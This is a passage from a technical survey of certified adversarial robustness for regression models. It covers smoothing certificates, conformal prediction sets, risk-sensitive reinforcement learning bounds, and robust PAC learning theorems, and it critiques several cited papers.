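Some methods use the average score only to make a yes-or-no decision. Conformal prediction, for example, outputs a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It scores how well each label fits the input and keeps those that reach a cutoff set using labelled calibration examples. An attacker can lower the true label's score until the label drops out of the set. To prevent this, the user can lower the cutoff by as much as the attack could lower the score, but the set may then include more wrong labels.

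Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024), in *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*, applied the threshold sum to this problem. It gave smaller prediction sets than a bound based on the mean on every dataset they tried, because it limits the fall in the average score more tightly. But it typically needed about 10,000 noisy copies per input, and the sets grew considerably with fewer than 2,000.

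A year later, *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) replaced the average with the share of copies whose score reaches one fixed threshold. On CIFAR-10, about 150 copies were enough for small prediction sets. With that many copies and 99.9% confidence, the inequality that covers all thresholds has a margin of 16 percentage points, while an exact limit for one threshold has a margin of 4.5 points when all the copies agree.

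Binarising also means that one certificate covers every input and label, because the same required share applies to all of them. If a label normally needs half of its noisy copies to reach the threshold, allowing for an attack of size 0.5σ lowers this to Φ(−0.5), or 31%. The scores also no longer need to be bounded. This is in effect percentile smoothing again, which suggests that certifying an average is worth the extra sampling only when the user needs the average itself.

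### Expected returns

One such case is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn rewards. The return is the total reward from one round of a game or task. To certify the expected return, the user adds noise to everything the program observes, runs it for many rounds and treats each round's return as one output. The attacker can alter the observations, up to a limit on the total change over the round.

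The attacker can also react to earlier events, which an attacker on a single image cannot do. Kumar, Levine and Feizi proved in 2021 that this doesn't weaken the bound, because the attacker can do no more damage than by using the whole budget on the first observation, so the threshold sum applies unchanged. Suppose a program that balances a pole earns the maximum of 200 points in 95% of noisy rounds and could earn as little as zero in the rest. Ignoring sampling error, an attacker with a budget of σ can't lower the program's average below 200 × Φ(1.64 − 1), or about 148.

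In *CAMP in the Odyssey*, Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) train programs to do better on this certificate. Their method widens the gap between the estimated values of the best and second-best actions, so a small change in the observation is less likely to change which action the program chooses. A second network, trained in the ordinary way, keeps these estimates from becoming inflated. Each certificate used 10,000 rounds. Compared with training on noisy observations alone, the method raised certified returns by up to a factor of two in pole balancing, with smaller gains in Atari games. It roughly doubled the training time in most of the games.

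When Wang and colleagues attacked the programs, average returns stayed above the certified values, as they should. But a program playing a game gets the return of one noisy round, which can be far below the average, whereas a smoothed regressor outputs the average itself.

For this reason, Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, certify a measure that penalises unreliable returns,

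(1/β) ln E[exp(β × return)], with β < 0,

where E means the average over rounds. For small β, it is close to the mean return minus |β|/2 times the variance. Their method considers every distribution of rounds within a certain distance of the original one and finds the one with the lowest value. To calculate that distance, they assume that the attacker alters only the first observation.

The threshold sum can also certify this measure, without that assumption. The measure always rises when returns rise, so one can certify the probability of reaching each return as before and weight each threshold differently. The bound remains tight because the same model is still the worst case at every threshold.

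Li and colleagues also varied β, which sets how strongly training penalises risk. In a simulated moon landing, certified values improved as β went from −0.3 to −0.7 but fell at −0.8. A simpler task, deciding when to repair a machine that wears out, suggests why. A cautious program repairs the machine earlier, so a slightly wrong reading of its condition is less likely to change the decision. If the program is too cautious, it pays for unnecessary repairs.

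## Certificates that only check whether outputs fall in a range

Certifying an average requires either bounded outputs or detailed knowledge of their distribution. A cruder approach checks only whether each noisy output lies in the tolerance interval. Outputs inside it count as valid, and the certificate bounds how far an attack can lower the share of valid outputs.

### One noisy run

*RS-Reg* (Rekavandi, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2024) calls a regressor robust with probability P at an input if its output stays valid with probability at least P under every attack up to a given size. The probability is over the random noise added to the input.

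Valid and invalid are two classes, so Cohen and colleagues' bound applies. If a share p of the noisy outputs is valid before an attack, requiring a share of at least P afterwards gives the certified radius

σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(P)).

Suppose σ is 0.25 and 95% of the house-price model's noisy outputs lie between $234,000 and $286,000. With P = 80%, the radius is 0.20, or 20 square metres of floor area. With P = 90% it shrinks to 0.09, and with P = 50% it grows to 0.41, which is the radius for a two-class smoothed classifier.

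This certificate covers the base model's output on one noisy copy of the input, although Rekavandi and colleagues present it as a certificate for the base model itself. It doesn't cover the output on the exact input, because changing that single output would leave p the same. Even for noisy copies, if P = 80%, an attacker could still make one output in five invalid, by any amount. If the model predicts several numbers, the definition applies to each separately, so three coordinates that are each valid 80% of the time may all be valid at once only 40% of the time.

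### Averaging the outputs

*RS-Reg* also tries to certify the average of n noisy outputs. Like other certificates for averages, this certificate requires bounded outputs. It calculates what share of the outputs can be invalid before the average could become invalid, assuming the invalid outputs all sit at the far end of the range.

Suppose the valid house prices average $260,000 and the model can output up to $1 million. The average is then guaranteed to stay at or below $286,000 only if at most 26/740, or 3.5%, of the outputs are invalid. Since 5% are invalid before any attack, there is no certificate. If the model can output only prices from $200,000 to $320,000, the guarantee holds with up to 43% of outputs invalid, and the radius for a large sample is about 0.37.

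This calculation assumes that the valid outputs still average close to the base model's original prediction after the attack. An attacker could instead push them all to the edge of the interval, and the user can't rule this out by looking at the unattacked input. A "discounted" version of the certificate drops the assumption but guarantees only a wider interval.

In 2024, Rekavandi and colleagues ran experiments with DSAC*, a model that estimates a camera's position from a photograph. They used 120 pictures of a Cambridge college court, a tolerance of 5 metres and P = 80%. The discounted certificate tripled the tolerance to 15 metres. Averaging reduced the position error, but even with the wider tolerance it gave smaller radii than a single noisy run, mainly because the assumed range of outputs was so wide.

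### Trimming before averaging

Later in 2024, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models*, by Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues, removed the need for bounded outputs. Their method, α-smoothing, sorts the n noisy outputs, discards a fraction α from each end and averages the rest. With α = 0 this is the ordinary average, and as α approaches one half it becomes the median.

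The proof counts invalid outputs. If there are no more of them than the method discards from one end, none can survive the trimming, wherever they fall. Everything left is valid, and so is its average. If each output is valid with probability q, the trimmed average is therefore valid with probability at least

Σ C(n, k)(1 − q)^k q^(n−k), summed from k = 0 to αn,

with αn rounded to a whole number. With 50 outputs and q = 90%, the guarantee is 0.5% without trimming, 94% with α = 0.15 and 99% with α = 0.2. Too little trimming is worse than none of this machinery, since below α ≈ 0.136 a single noisy run has the better guarantee.

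To find the radius, let q* be the smallest q for which this sum reaches P. The certified radius is then

σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q*)).

With 500 outputs, α = 0.49 and P = 90%, q* is only about 54%, and the radius in the house example rises from 0.09 for a single run to 0.39. If an attack is limited by the largest change to any one feature instead of by Euclidean distance, the formula divides the radius by the square root of the number of features. For a picture of 28 by 28 pixels, the divisor is 28.

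Counting outputs that are too high together with those that are too low gives a smaller certified radius than counting them separately, as it did for ensembles. Median smoothing avoids this loss. Suppose the 5% of invalid house prices are half too high and half too low. Then 97.5% of the outputs satisfy each limit, and checking the limits separately raises the radius from 0.39 to about 0.46. The difference matters more when the outputs are scattered. If 30% are too high, 30% too low and 40% valid, α-smoothing certifies nothing, while separate counts still give a radius of about 0.1.

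Rekavandi and colleagues tested α-smoothing on three Cambridge scenes with 1,633 photographs in all, using α = 0.35 and ten noisy copies per prediction. If 3.5 rounds up to 4, as their worked example implies, trimming leaves the two middle outputs, whose average is the ordinary median. On each scene, the method had a lower "certified median error" than a single noisy run at every attack size. On the college court, it roughly matched the discounted average without widening the tolerance.

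The error measure adds a penalty of only 1.5 metres when an attack exceeds the certified radius, but an uncertified prediction could be wrong by much more. The lower limits for p had only 75% confidence, so up to one in four could be too high. As in object detection, the radii are too small to cover many changes that people can't see, because σ was at most 0.1.

### What a yes-or-no test leaves out

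Zhang and Frank object that a yes-or-no test discards how far and in which direction the outputs move. That information doesn't matter for poisoned votes, which can take any value. But an attacker who alters the input can only shift the distribution of noisy copies, so a model whose outputs change gradually across that distribution is harder to manipulate than one whose outputs jump, even when both have the same share of valid outputs.

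Another objection concerns where the interval is centred. The definition in *RS-Reg* centres it on the true value, but the paper's results for averages use the base model's output on the original input. The α-smoothing paper repeats the definition, then tells the user to set the interval around that same output. The model in use is the smoothed one, and its prediction may differ from the base model's.

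In one of Zhang and Frank's examples, a model estimated an age of 26.55 from a photograph of a 26-year-old, but its average estimate on noisy copies (the smoothed estimate) was 28.24. With a tolerance of 5 years, an interval around the base model's estimate runs from 21.55 to 31.55. The smoothed estimate could fall by 6.7 years but rise by only 3.3 before leaving this interval.

Zhang and Frank say that simply moving the interval to the smoothed prediction breaks the proof, because the centre then depends on the same random outputs that the method counts. This problem is less serious than the method's loss of information, and it seems easy to repair. The user can compute the centre from one set of noisy copies and estimate p from a fresh set, so that the centre is fixed before the counting starts.

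### A bound from the variance

Zhang and Frank smooth with the ordinary average and certify how far an attack can move it. Let C be the variance of the outputs f on noisy copies of the original input, and let R be the size of the attack. The tolerance ε is now the furthest the average may move.

Schuchardt and colleagues' variance bound for classifier scores applies here too. It uses the ratio L of a noisy copy's probability after the attack to its probability before. Let E mean the average over noisy copies of the original input. Since L has an average of 1, the prediction moves by

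E[fL] − E[f] = E[(f − E[f])(L − 1)].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the product of the standard deviations of f and L, which with Gaussian noise is

√C × √(exp(R²/σ²) − 1).

Setting this equal to ε and solving for R gives the certified radius

R = σ√log(1 + ε²/C),

where log is the natural logarithm.

Suppose the house-price outputs have a standard deviation of $15,000 when σ is 0.25, and the user accepts a shift of $26,000. Then ε²/C = (26/15)² = 3.0, and R = 0.25 × √(log 4.0) = 0.29, or 29 square metres. The formula needs no upper or lower limit on the outputs.

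The radius is sensitive to rare extreme outputs. If one output in 1,000 is off by a further $1 million, the standard deviation rises to about $35,000 and the radius falls to 0.17. The same errors would barely affect a test of whether outputs are valid, because they lower the share of valid outputs by only 0.1 percentage points.

### What the gradient adds

The variance doesn't show whether the outputs differ because the model follows a steady slope or because it fluctuates. Zhang and Frank therefore also estimate the gradient G of the smoothed model, which gives the direction in which its prediction rises fastest and how steeply it rises. They multiply each output by the noise added to its input, average the results and divide by σ², which requires no access to the model's internals.

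A slope of size ‖G‖ accounts for σ²‖G‖² of the variance, so C can never be smaller than that. The prediction then moves by at most

R‖G‖ + √(C − σ²‖G‖²) × √(exp(R²/σ²) − 1 − R²/σ²).

The first term is the movement along the slope, and the second is the most the remaining variance can add. The worst attack points along the gradient, so only the gradient's size matters. A computer finds the largest R that keeps the total within the tolerance.

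In the house example, one unit of input is 100 square metres, and the radius depends on the slope as follows.

| Slope of the smoothed model, per unit | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| Unknown | 0.29 |
| $0 | 0.33 |
| $20,000 | 0.31 |
| $40,000 | 0.29 |
| $60,000 | 0.43 |

A slope of $60,000 accounts for all the variance, so the model must be linear and the radius is 26/60. At $40,000, knowing the gradient adds almost nothing, because that is close to the worst-case slope under the variance bound. The gain can be much larger when the attack is small compared with the noise, because the variance bound then has to cover the steepest slope consistent with C. Measuring a gentler slope rules that case out.

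The worst-case base model takes only two values in classification, but in regression it is a real-valued function. If only the variance is known, this function's deviation from its mean is proportional to L − 1, so it grows exponentially in the direction of the attack. Knowing the gradient adds a linear term to the function. If the outputs also have fixed limits, the function is clipped at those limits, and the mean matters because it determines the distance to each one. The worst-case function takes only two values again only when the variance is large enough that every output is at one of the limits.

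### The 2026 comparison

Zhang and Frank compared their method with α-smoothing on three simple functions of two inputs, where they could compute the true radius numerically. Their method gave a larger average radius for all three functions at both tolerances, and neither method exceeded the true radius. The gap was smallest on a smooth bowl (0.250 against 0.231) and largest on a function with two plateaus and a narrow slope between them (0.448 against 0.186).

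They then tested the methods on images. One network estimated the angles of 100 rotated handwritten digits from MNIST, with a tolerance of 10°. Another, trained earlier by other researchers, estimated the ages of 100 people from photographs, with a tolerance of 6 years. For each method, they picked the noise level that gave the largest average radius. On the digits, that radius was 0.210 for their method with the gradient and 0.120 for α-smoothing. On the faces, it was 2.152 and 0.817.

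The results at each noise level are more mixed. All the columns show average certified radii. Zhang and Frank's certificates also use the mean and the limits on the outputs. The rotation figures for their method use slightly stricter confidence levels than the headline comparison.

| σ | Rotation, variance | Rotation, variance and gradient | Rotation, α-smoothing | Age, variance | Age, variance and gradient | Age, α-smoothing |
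|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.090 | 0.078 | 0.120 | 0.095 | 0.126 | 0.097 |
| 0.12 | 0.058 | 0.068 | 0.049 | 0.168 | 0.239 | 0.100 |
| 0.25 | 0.045 | 0.081 | 0.002 | 0.396 | 0.617 | 0.147 |
| 0.50 | 0.059 | 0.156 | 0.000 | 1.054 | 1.520 | 0.526 |
| 0.75 | 0.064 | 0.207 | 0.000 | 1.651 | 2.152 | 0.817 |

On the digits, α-smoothing was better at the lowest noise level, and the new method overtook it only with far more noise. Zhang and Frank count this tolerance of noise as a strength. But they chose the noise level by radius alone, and a smoothed model can be stable because it no longer responds to its input.

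The variance column suggests that something like this happened on the digits. At σ = 0.75, the average radius was 0.064. If the solver was accurate, the variance formula implies that the noisy outputs had a standard deviation of at least 117° on average, compared with 104° for angles picked at random. The average of such scattered outputs is unlikely to be a good prediction. But Zhang and Frank report that, at this noise level, 95% of the digits were both certified at a radius of 0.15 and within 10° of the true angle, compared with 39% for α-smoothing at its best setting. The paper's appendix calls the scored output both the "clean model prediction" and the "smoothed model output", so they may have scored the unsmoothed model.

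α-smoothing certified nothing for 59 of the 100 faces. Its average over the other 41 was about 1.99, not far below the new method's overall average of 2.152. The new method was better on 76 faces, by an average of 1.830, and α-smoothing was better on the other 24, by an average of 0.234.

Many of the zeros probably come from where the interval is centred. A face reaches a radius of 1.65 from the variance only if its noisy outputs have a standard deviation of less than a year. α-smoothing would then fail only if those outputs clustered around an age more than about 6 years from the base model's original estimate. Centring the interval on the smoothed prediction, and using fresh noise for the count, might therefore remove much of the gap. The predictions would still be inaccurate, since the unsmoothed model's average error was already 6.73 years, more than the tolerance, and Zhang and Frank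 found that the error grew with the noise.

The experiments did not include median smoothing, which also certifies the smoothed prediction. Adding it would show how much of the improvement comes from the variance and gradient.

### Two meanings of 90%

Zhang and Frank ran both methods at a "success probability" of 0.9, but the term means something different in each. In α-smoothing, it is the probability that the trimmed average falls in the interval after an attack, so one attacked prediction in ten may fall outside even if p is known exactly. In the new method, it is the confidence that the estimated variance and gradient are within their limits. If they are, the exact average stays within tolerance under every attack up to the radius.

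This hardly affects the comparison of radii. With 500 outputs and α = 0.49, as in these experiments, raising P from 90% to 99% shortens the α-smoothing radius by only about 0.06σ. It does affect what a user can rely on. More samples can make the new method's estimates more accurate, but they can't make a guarantee with P = 90% certain.

### How far to trust the estimates

We can calculate an exact confidence limit for the share of valid outputs at any sample size. Zhang and Frank's limits for the variance and gradient rely on a normal approximation, which becomes exact only as the sample size approaches infinity. They acknowledge this and found the approximation accurate with about 10,000 noisy copies, but they tested it on only one digit. A sample can also miss rare extreme outputs.

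The gradient is hard to estimate for images. For the photograph of the 26-year-old, the largest sample gave a variance of 0.971 and a gradient of size 27.73 at σ = 0.06. These cannot both be right, because a gradient that large requires a variance of at least 0.0036 × 27.73² = 2.77. The gradient is probably the wrong one, since it has 12,288 components and was estimated from 10,000 noisy copies. The radius reported for this face, 0.1088, is exactly what the variance formula gives without any gradient.

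The results on digits raise a similar doubt. An extra true constraint can't weaken an exact bound, but adding the gradient constraint at σ = 0.06 lowered the average radius from 0.090 to 0.078. The loss from either the estimates or the solver must have outweighed the gain from the gradient.

Zhang and Frank also attacked the smoothed rotation model at σ = 0.5. For 18 of the 100 digits, no attack up to size 5 moved the prediction by more than 10°. For the other 82, the smallest successful attack averaged 3.4 times the certified radius, so most certificates were conservative. Two were wrong, and for one of these an attack of only 39% of the certified radius succeeded.

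Two failures in 100 is within the 5% that the confidence level allowed in this test. But an attack search can miss the best attack, so the true number of failures may be higher. The test also measured a circular average, which treats 180° and −180° as the same angle, while the certificate covers the ordinary average. This difference may explain some of the mismatch, in either direction.

### Too few neighbours to average over

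Smoothing can also make predictions less accurate. In *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, Hou, Peng and Yang (2026) tested α-smoothing on a mathematical idealisation of very wide neural networks, trained until the models fitted every error in their training data. They had proved that such overfitting makes these models' predictions vulnerable to small changes in the input. They measured the average squared error under attack and did not compute certificates.

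With one input feature, noise of 0.1 and α = 0.35 or 0.49, smoothing kept this error stable however long the training lasted. It did poorly on artificial data with five features and on medical data with ten, which Hou and colleagues describe as high-dimensional. Image models take far more inputs than that, so smoothing may also do poorly on ordinary tables of data.

A likely reason is that smoothing has fewer training points to average over. With one feature and 400 points spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 80 lie within 0.1 of a typical input, and their errors largely cancel. With five features, the same noise moves an input by about 0.22 in total, and on average about one of 400 training points lies within that distance. More noise would reach more points but would blur the pattern the model is supposed to learn.

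## Robust learning theorems for real-valued functions

A certificate applies to a model that is already trained. Learning theorists ask whether a training method, given enough data, will find a model that withstands test-time attacks.

Robust learning theorems define the threat model by assigning each input a set of altered versions that the attacker can substitute for it. The training data are clean and come from the same source as future inputs. A model's robust error is its average error on future inputs when the attacker always picks the worst altered version. In robust PAC (probably approximately correct) learning, a method learns a class of models if, given enough data from any source, it is very likely to produce a model whose robust error is within a small ε of the best in the class. Because these theorems bound average error, they do not certify individual predictions.

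### When the learner has to leave the class

The VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension of a class of classifiers is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Suppose each classifier labels a house expensive if its floor area is at least some cutoff, and cheap otherwise. The class can give a single house either label. But no cutoff labels the smaller of two houses expensive and the larger one cheap, so the VC dimension is 1.

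Without attacks, a class is learnable from a finite amount of data exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and choosing the classifier with the fewest training errors is enough to learn it. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) proved in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that this method can fail under attack, even when the VC dimension is 1.

A small version of their construction has three houses, A, B and C, all expensive, and three classifiers. Each classifier calls every input expensive except one altered version of one house. The first has this weak spot near A, the second near B and the third near C. Future data contain only two of the houses, in equal numbers, so the classifier with its weak spot near the missing house is perfectly robust. A learner that has seen only A can rule out the first classifier but has to guess between the other two, and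 a wrong guess gives a robust error of 50%. A majority vote of all three has no weak spot, because at most one of them is wrong on any input.

That vote is not one of the three classifiers. A learner is proper if it always returns a member of the class, and improper otherwise.

More data would also solve the problem here. But Montasser and colleagues build a larger version for every sample size, in which any proper learner has at least a one-in-seven chance of a robust error above 1/8. They then combine these versions into one class, still with VC dimension 1, that no proper learner can robustly learn from any amount of data. They also prove that an improper learner can robustly learn every class with finite VC dimension, whatever alterations the attacker can make.

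### Shattering with a margin

Attias and Hanneke (2024), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability of Real-Valued Functions*, extend the positive result to functions with outputs between 0 and 1. In place of the VC dimension they use the fat-shattering dimension, which counts only differences larger than a margin γ. A class shatters the inputs x₁, …, x_k with margin γ if there are thresholds r₁, …, r_k such that, for every way of assigning "high" or "low" to the inputs, some function in the class is

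at least r_i + γ at every "high" input and at most r_i − γ at every "low" one.

The dimension fat(γ) is the largest k for which this is possible.

One example is the class of all curves that give a house price between zero and $1 million for floor areas from 50 to 250 square metres, and that rise or fall by at most $5,000 per square metre. Suppose the margin is $50,000, or 0.05 when prices are scaled to run from 0 to 1. To shatter two floor areas, the class must contain one curve that is at least $50,000 above its threshold at the first area and at least $50,000 below at the second, and another curve that does the reverse. Whatever the thresholds, at least one of these curves must change by $100,000 or more between the two areas, so the areas must be at least 20 square metres apart. At most 11 areas fit in the range, and curves that zigzag around $500,000 shatter 11 evenly spaced areas, so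 fat(0.05) = 11. With a margin of $5,000, the areas can be 2 square metres apart and the dimension is 101.

Without a margin, curves with tiny zigzags around $500,000 can be above it at some floor areas and below it at others, in any pattern and for any number of floor areas. The classifiers obtained by thresholding the curves at $500,000 therefore have infinite VC dimension.

### Why not one classifier per threshold

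Training a separate robust classifier for each of many thresholds ("more than $200,000?", "more than $300,000?") and reading off the price doesn't always remove the need for a new theorem. The house-price curves, for example, have infinite VC dimension at a threshold such as $500,000, so the binary theorem doesn't apply to them.

Even where it does apply, the classifiers may contradict each other, for instance by putting a house above $300,000 but not above $200,000. This couldn't happen when binarised votes replaced a median, because all the thresholds applied to the same votes.

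Counting the "yes" answers always gives a single price, but in general it guarantees only that the robust error is at most about twice the best possible. Suppose attacks can push the best function's prediction for any house up to $20,000 too high or too low. Its robust error is $20,000, but attacks can change its answers at thresholds across a $40,000 range. The trained classifiers are guaranteed only to make about as many mistakes at each threshold as the best function does. If those mistakes all push the price up, it ends up $40,000 too high.

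### Building one predictor

Attias and Hanneke instead combine real-valued functions, each trained on a few examples. Their more data-efficient method has five steps.

1. Find the function in the class with the lowest robust error on the training data. For each training example, record the largest error that an attack can cause in this function. This is the example's cutoff.
2. Add every altered version of every training example to the data, with the original's label.
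3. For every set of d training examples, find a function in the class whose error under attack exceeds their cutoffs by at most ε. Here d is roughly the fat-shattering dimension. Then group the altered inputs so that each function in this pool has nearly the same error on every input in a group, and keep one input per group.
4. Choose functions from the pool one at a time, each time giving more weight to the inputs on which the last choice missed its cutoff. Combine the chosen functions by a weighted median.
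5. Draw a smaller number k of these functions at random, in proportion to their weights, and predict their ordinary median.

The fourth step, boosting, works because some function in the pool nearly meets the cutoffs on at least two thirds of the weight, however the inputs are weighted. After enough rounds, the functions that nearly meet the cutoff at any given input hold more than half the voting weight.

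Here the median replaces the majority vote. In the binary proof, boosting continues until at least five ninths of the classifiers are right on every altered input, so their majority is right too. In regression, if functions with more than half the total weight predict values within an interval around the label, the weighted median also lies in that interval. The fifth step removes the weights by drawing functions at random, with those of greater weight more likely to be drawn.

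The proof uses sample compression to show that the result holds on new data, because the usual argument, that training error is close to true error for every function in the class at once, can fail under attack. Each of the k functions depends only on its d examples and their rounded cutoffs, so the whole predictor depends on only about kd examples. The rest of the training data serve as a test set. The number of ways to choose kd examples is limited, so a predictor that does well on all the others is unlikely to have done so by chance.

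This proof shows what is possible, but the method is far from practical. With 1,000 training examples and d = 11, the pool would contain more than 10²⁵ functions.

### Gaps in the printed proof

The printed proof has some gaps, which all seem repairable. For example, two similar houses that sold for $250,000 and $260,000 may share an altered version. The proof keeps only the label of whichever house comes first in the data, so it doesn't bound the error for the other one. Keeping a copy of the altered version with each label solves this.

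The grouping causes a similar problem, because an input from an example with a large cutoff may represent one from an example with a small cutoff, and the proof then guarantees only the larger error bound. Grouping inputs only when their cutoffs are also similar avoids this and hardly changes the amount of data needed.

The check in the fifth step is too strict as printed. It rejects a draw if, for any training example, attacks can fool at least half of the functions. Suppose the three classifiers above all had weak spots near house A, but at different points. An attacker could fool each of them, but never two with the same input, so their vote would still be robust. The check should therefore apply to each altered input separately.

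### How much data the theorems require

In the realizable setting, some function in the class meets the target on every example under every attack. In the agnostic setting, there may be no such function, and the learner only has to do nearly as well as the best function in the class.

Attias and Hanneke measure robust error either as the average size of the worst error an attack can cause or as the share of inputs on which an attack can push the prediction outside a tolerance. If the best function's tolerance is η, the learner is allowed η + β. The table gives sufficient sample sizes, omitting constants and logarithms, with the 2019 binary results for comparison. An asterisk marks a dual dimension.

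| Task | Setting | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Realizable | VC × VC* / ε |
| Classification | Agnostic | VC × VC* / ε² |
| Regression within a tolerance | Realizable | fat(β) × fat*(β) / ε |
| Regression within a tolerance | Agnostic | fat(β) × fat*(β) / ε² |
| Regression, average absolute error | Agnostic | fat(ε) × fat*(ε) / ε² |

For squared error, the margin in the last row is ε/2 instead of ε.

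The dual dimension swaps the roles of functions and inputs. It is the largest number of functions for which the inputs can produce every pattern of high and low values. It affects how many functions the fifth step of the proof has to keep. In general, it can be exponentially larger than the ordinary dimension. For the house-price curves at a margin of $50,000, the general bound is about 80 million, up to a constant factor, but the true value is 3. It can't be larger because shattering k curves takes 2^k floor areas at least 20 square metres apart, and only 11 fit.

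The result for average error doesn't follow from the one for a fixed tolerance. Suppose the best function is off by $100,000 on a tenth of houses and exact on the rest, so its average error is $10,000. A learner with a tolerance of $100,000 might be off by that much on nine tenths of houses and by $1 million on the others, for an average of $190,000. On the scale from 0 to 1, the best error is 0.01 and the learner's is 0.19. Attias and Hanneke show that a single tolerance gives an error of about the square root of the best error (their printed bound omits a factor of about 2). Their main method therefore records a separate cutoff for each example.

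### Convex classes

The impossibility result for proper learners carries over to regression, because a classifier is a real-valued function with outputs of 0 and 1. Some classes of real-valued functions therefore have a small fat-shattering dimension but no proper robust learner.

Convex classes avoid this problem. A class is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members, as the class of linear functions does. If the three classifiers output 1 for "expensive" and 0 for "cheap", their average is 2/3 at each weak spot and 1 everywhere else. With 100 such classifiers, the average never falls below 0.99. A convex class would contain these averages, so a proper learner could return them.

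Attias and Hanneke prove that every convex class with a finite fat-shattering dimension at every margin has a proper robust learner. The learner averages functions from the class instead of taking their median, because convexity guarantees that the average is also in the class. For example, the average of several straight lines is a straight line, while their median usually has kinks.

Averaging needs more accurate functions, since each one affects the result. Each has to nearly meet the cutoffs on all but a share ε of the weight, instead of on two thirds. Because outputs lie between 0 and 1, the failures then add at most about ε to the average error. The sufficient sample size rises to

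fat(ε)³ × fat*(ε) / ε⁵.

With a fat-shattering dimension of 11 and ε = 0.05, that is almost a million times the figure for the median. The gap may be due more to the proof than to convex classes themselves, since Attias and Hanneke give no matching lower bound. They also do not show that simply minimising robust error on the training data works for convex classes.

In both regression and classification, a finite dimension is sufficient but not necessary for robust learning. If the attacker can replace any input with any other, no function does better than a constant, so even the class of all functions is learnable, although its dimension is infinite. Attias and Hanneke leave open what condition is necessary.

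### Removing the dual dimension

Two 2026 papers, Montasser's *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* and Hanneke and Shaeiri's *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, independently removed the dual dimension from the binary theorem's sample size in the realizable setting, leaving about VC/ε. Hanneke and Shaeiri also proved a bound of VC/ε² for the agnostic setting. Up to constants, these bounds match the requirements for learning without an attacker. They describe the worst case over all data sources, so robust learning can still require more data than ordinary learning for particular sources.

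Both methods use bagging. Hanneke and Shaeiri train a robust classifier on every subset of the m training examples and take a majority vote. To test the vote on one example, they use only the classifiers trained without it. If an attacker can fool this vote on q of the examples, then each of the q has an altered input that at least half the classifiers trained without that example get wrong. All the classifiers trained with the example get that input right. Taking one such input per example, a classifier is wrong on at least a quarter of the q inputs on average, and each error happens only on an example missing from its subset. Only subsets that omit the same r examples can produce a given pattern of r errors, and these make up at most 1 in 2^r of all subsets. A class with a small VC dimension can't produce enough patterns to account for all the subsets unless q is also small. The proof gives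 q ≤ 60 × VC, however large m is, so the expected error rate shrinks in proportion to 1/m.

The dual dimension also affects computation, because Montasser's method trains a number of classifiers proportional to it. Montasser proves that this much training is sometimes unavoidable if a learner can use the class only by requesting robust classifiers fitted to data it chooses. For some classes with a VC dimension of 10, such a learner has at least a one-in-three chance of a robust error above 1/5 if it trains fewer than 2,047 classifiers, however much data it has.

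For regression without an attacker, *An Agnostic Sample Compression Scheme for Squared Loss of Near-Linear Size* (Zhang, Yang and Wang, 2026) also removes the dual dimension from the size of the compressed sample. A low average error allows a few training points to have large errors, so boosting can stop early, and the method can keep every function instead of drawing a smaller set. This shortcut doesn't carry over directly to robust regression, because an attacker can cause a large error on every example if each has just one badly predicted altered version, and these versions may be a tiny share of all the altered inputs.

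Nobody appears to have published a robust regression theorem that avoids the dual dimension. Hanneke and Shaeiri's counting argument does seem to extend to the realizable setting with a tolerance, if the vote is replaced with a median. A function trained on an example stays within η of that example's label under attack. If the median of the functions trained without the example is off by more than η + β, at least half of those functions are too. The gap of β leaves room to round the outputs, and the fat-shattering dimension at a margin proportional to β then limits the number of patterns. The required sample size would fall to about fat(β)/ε, up to logarithmic factors.
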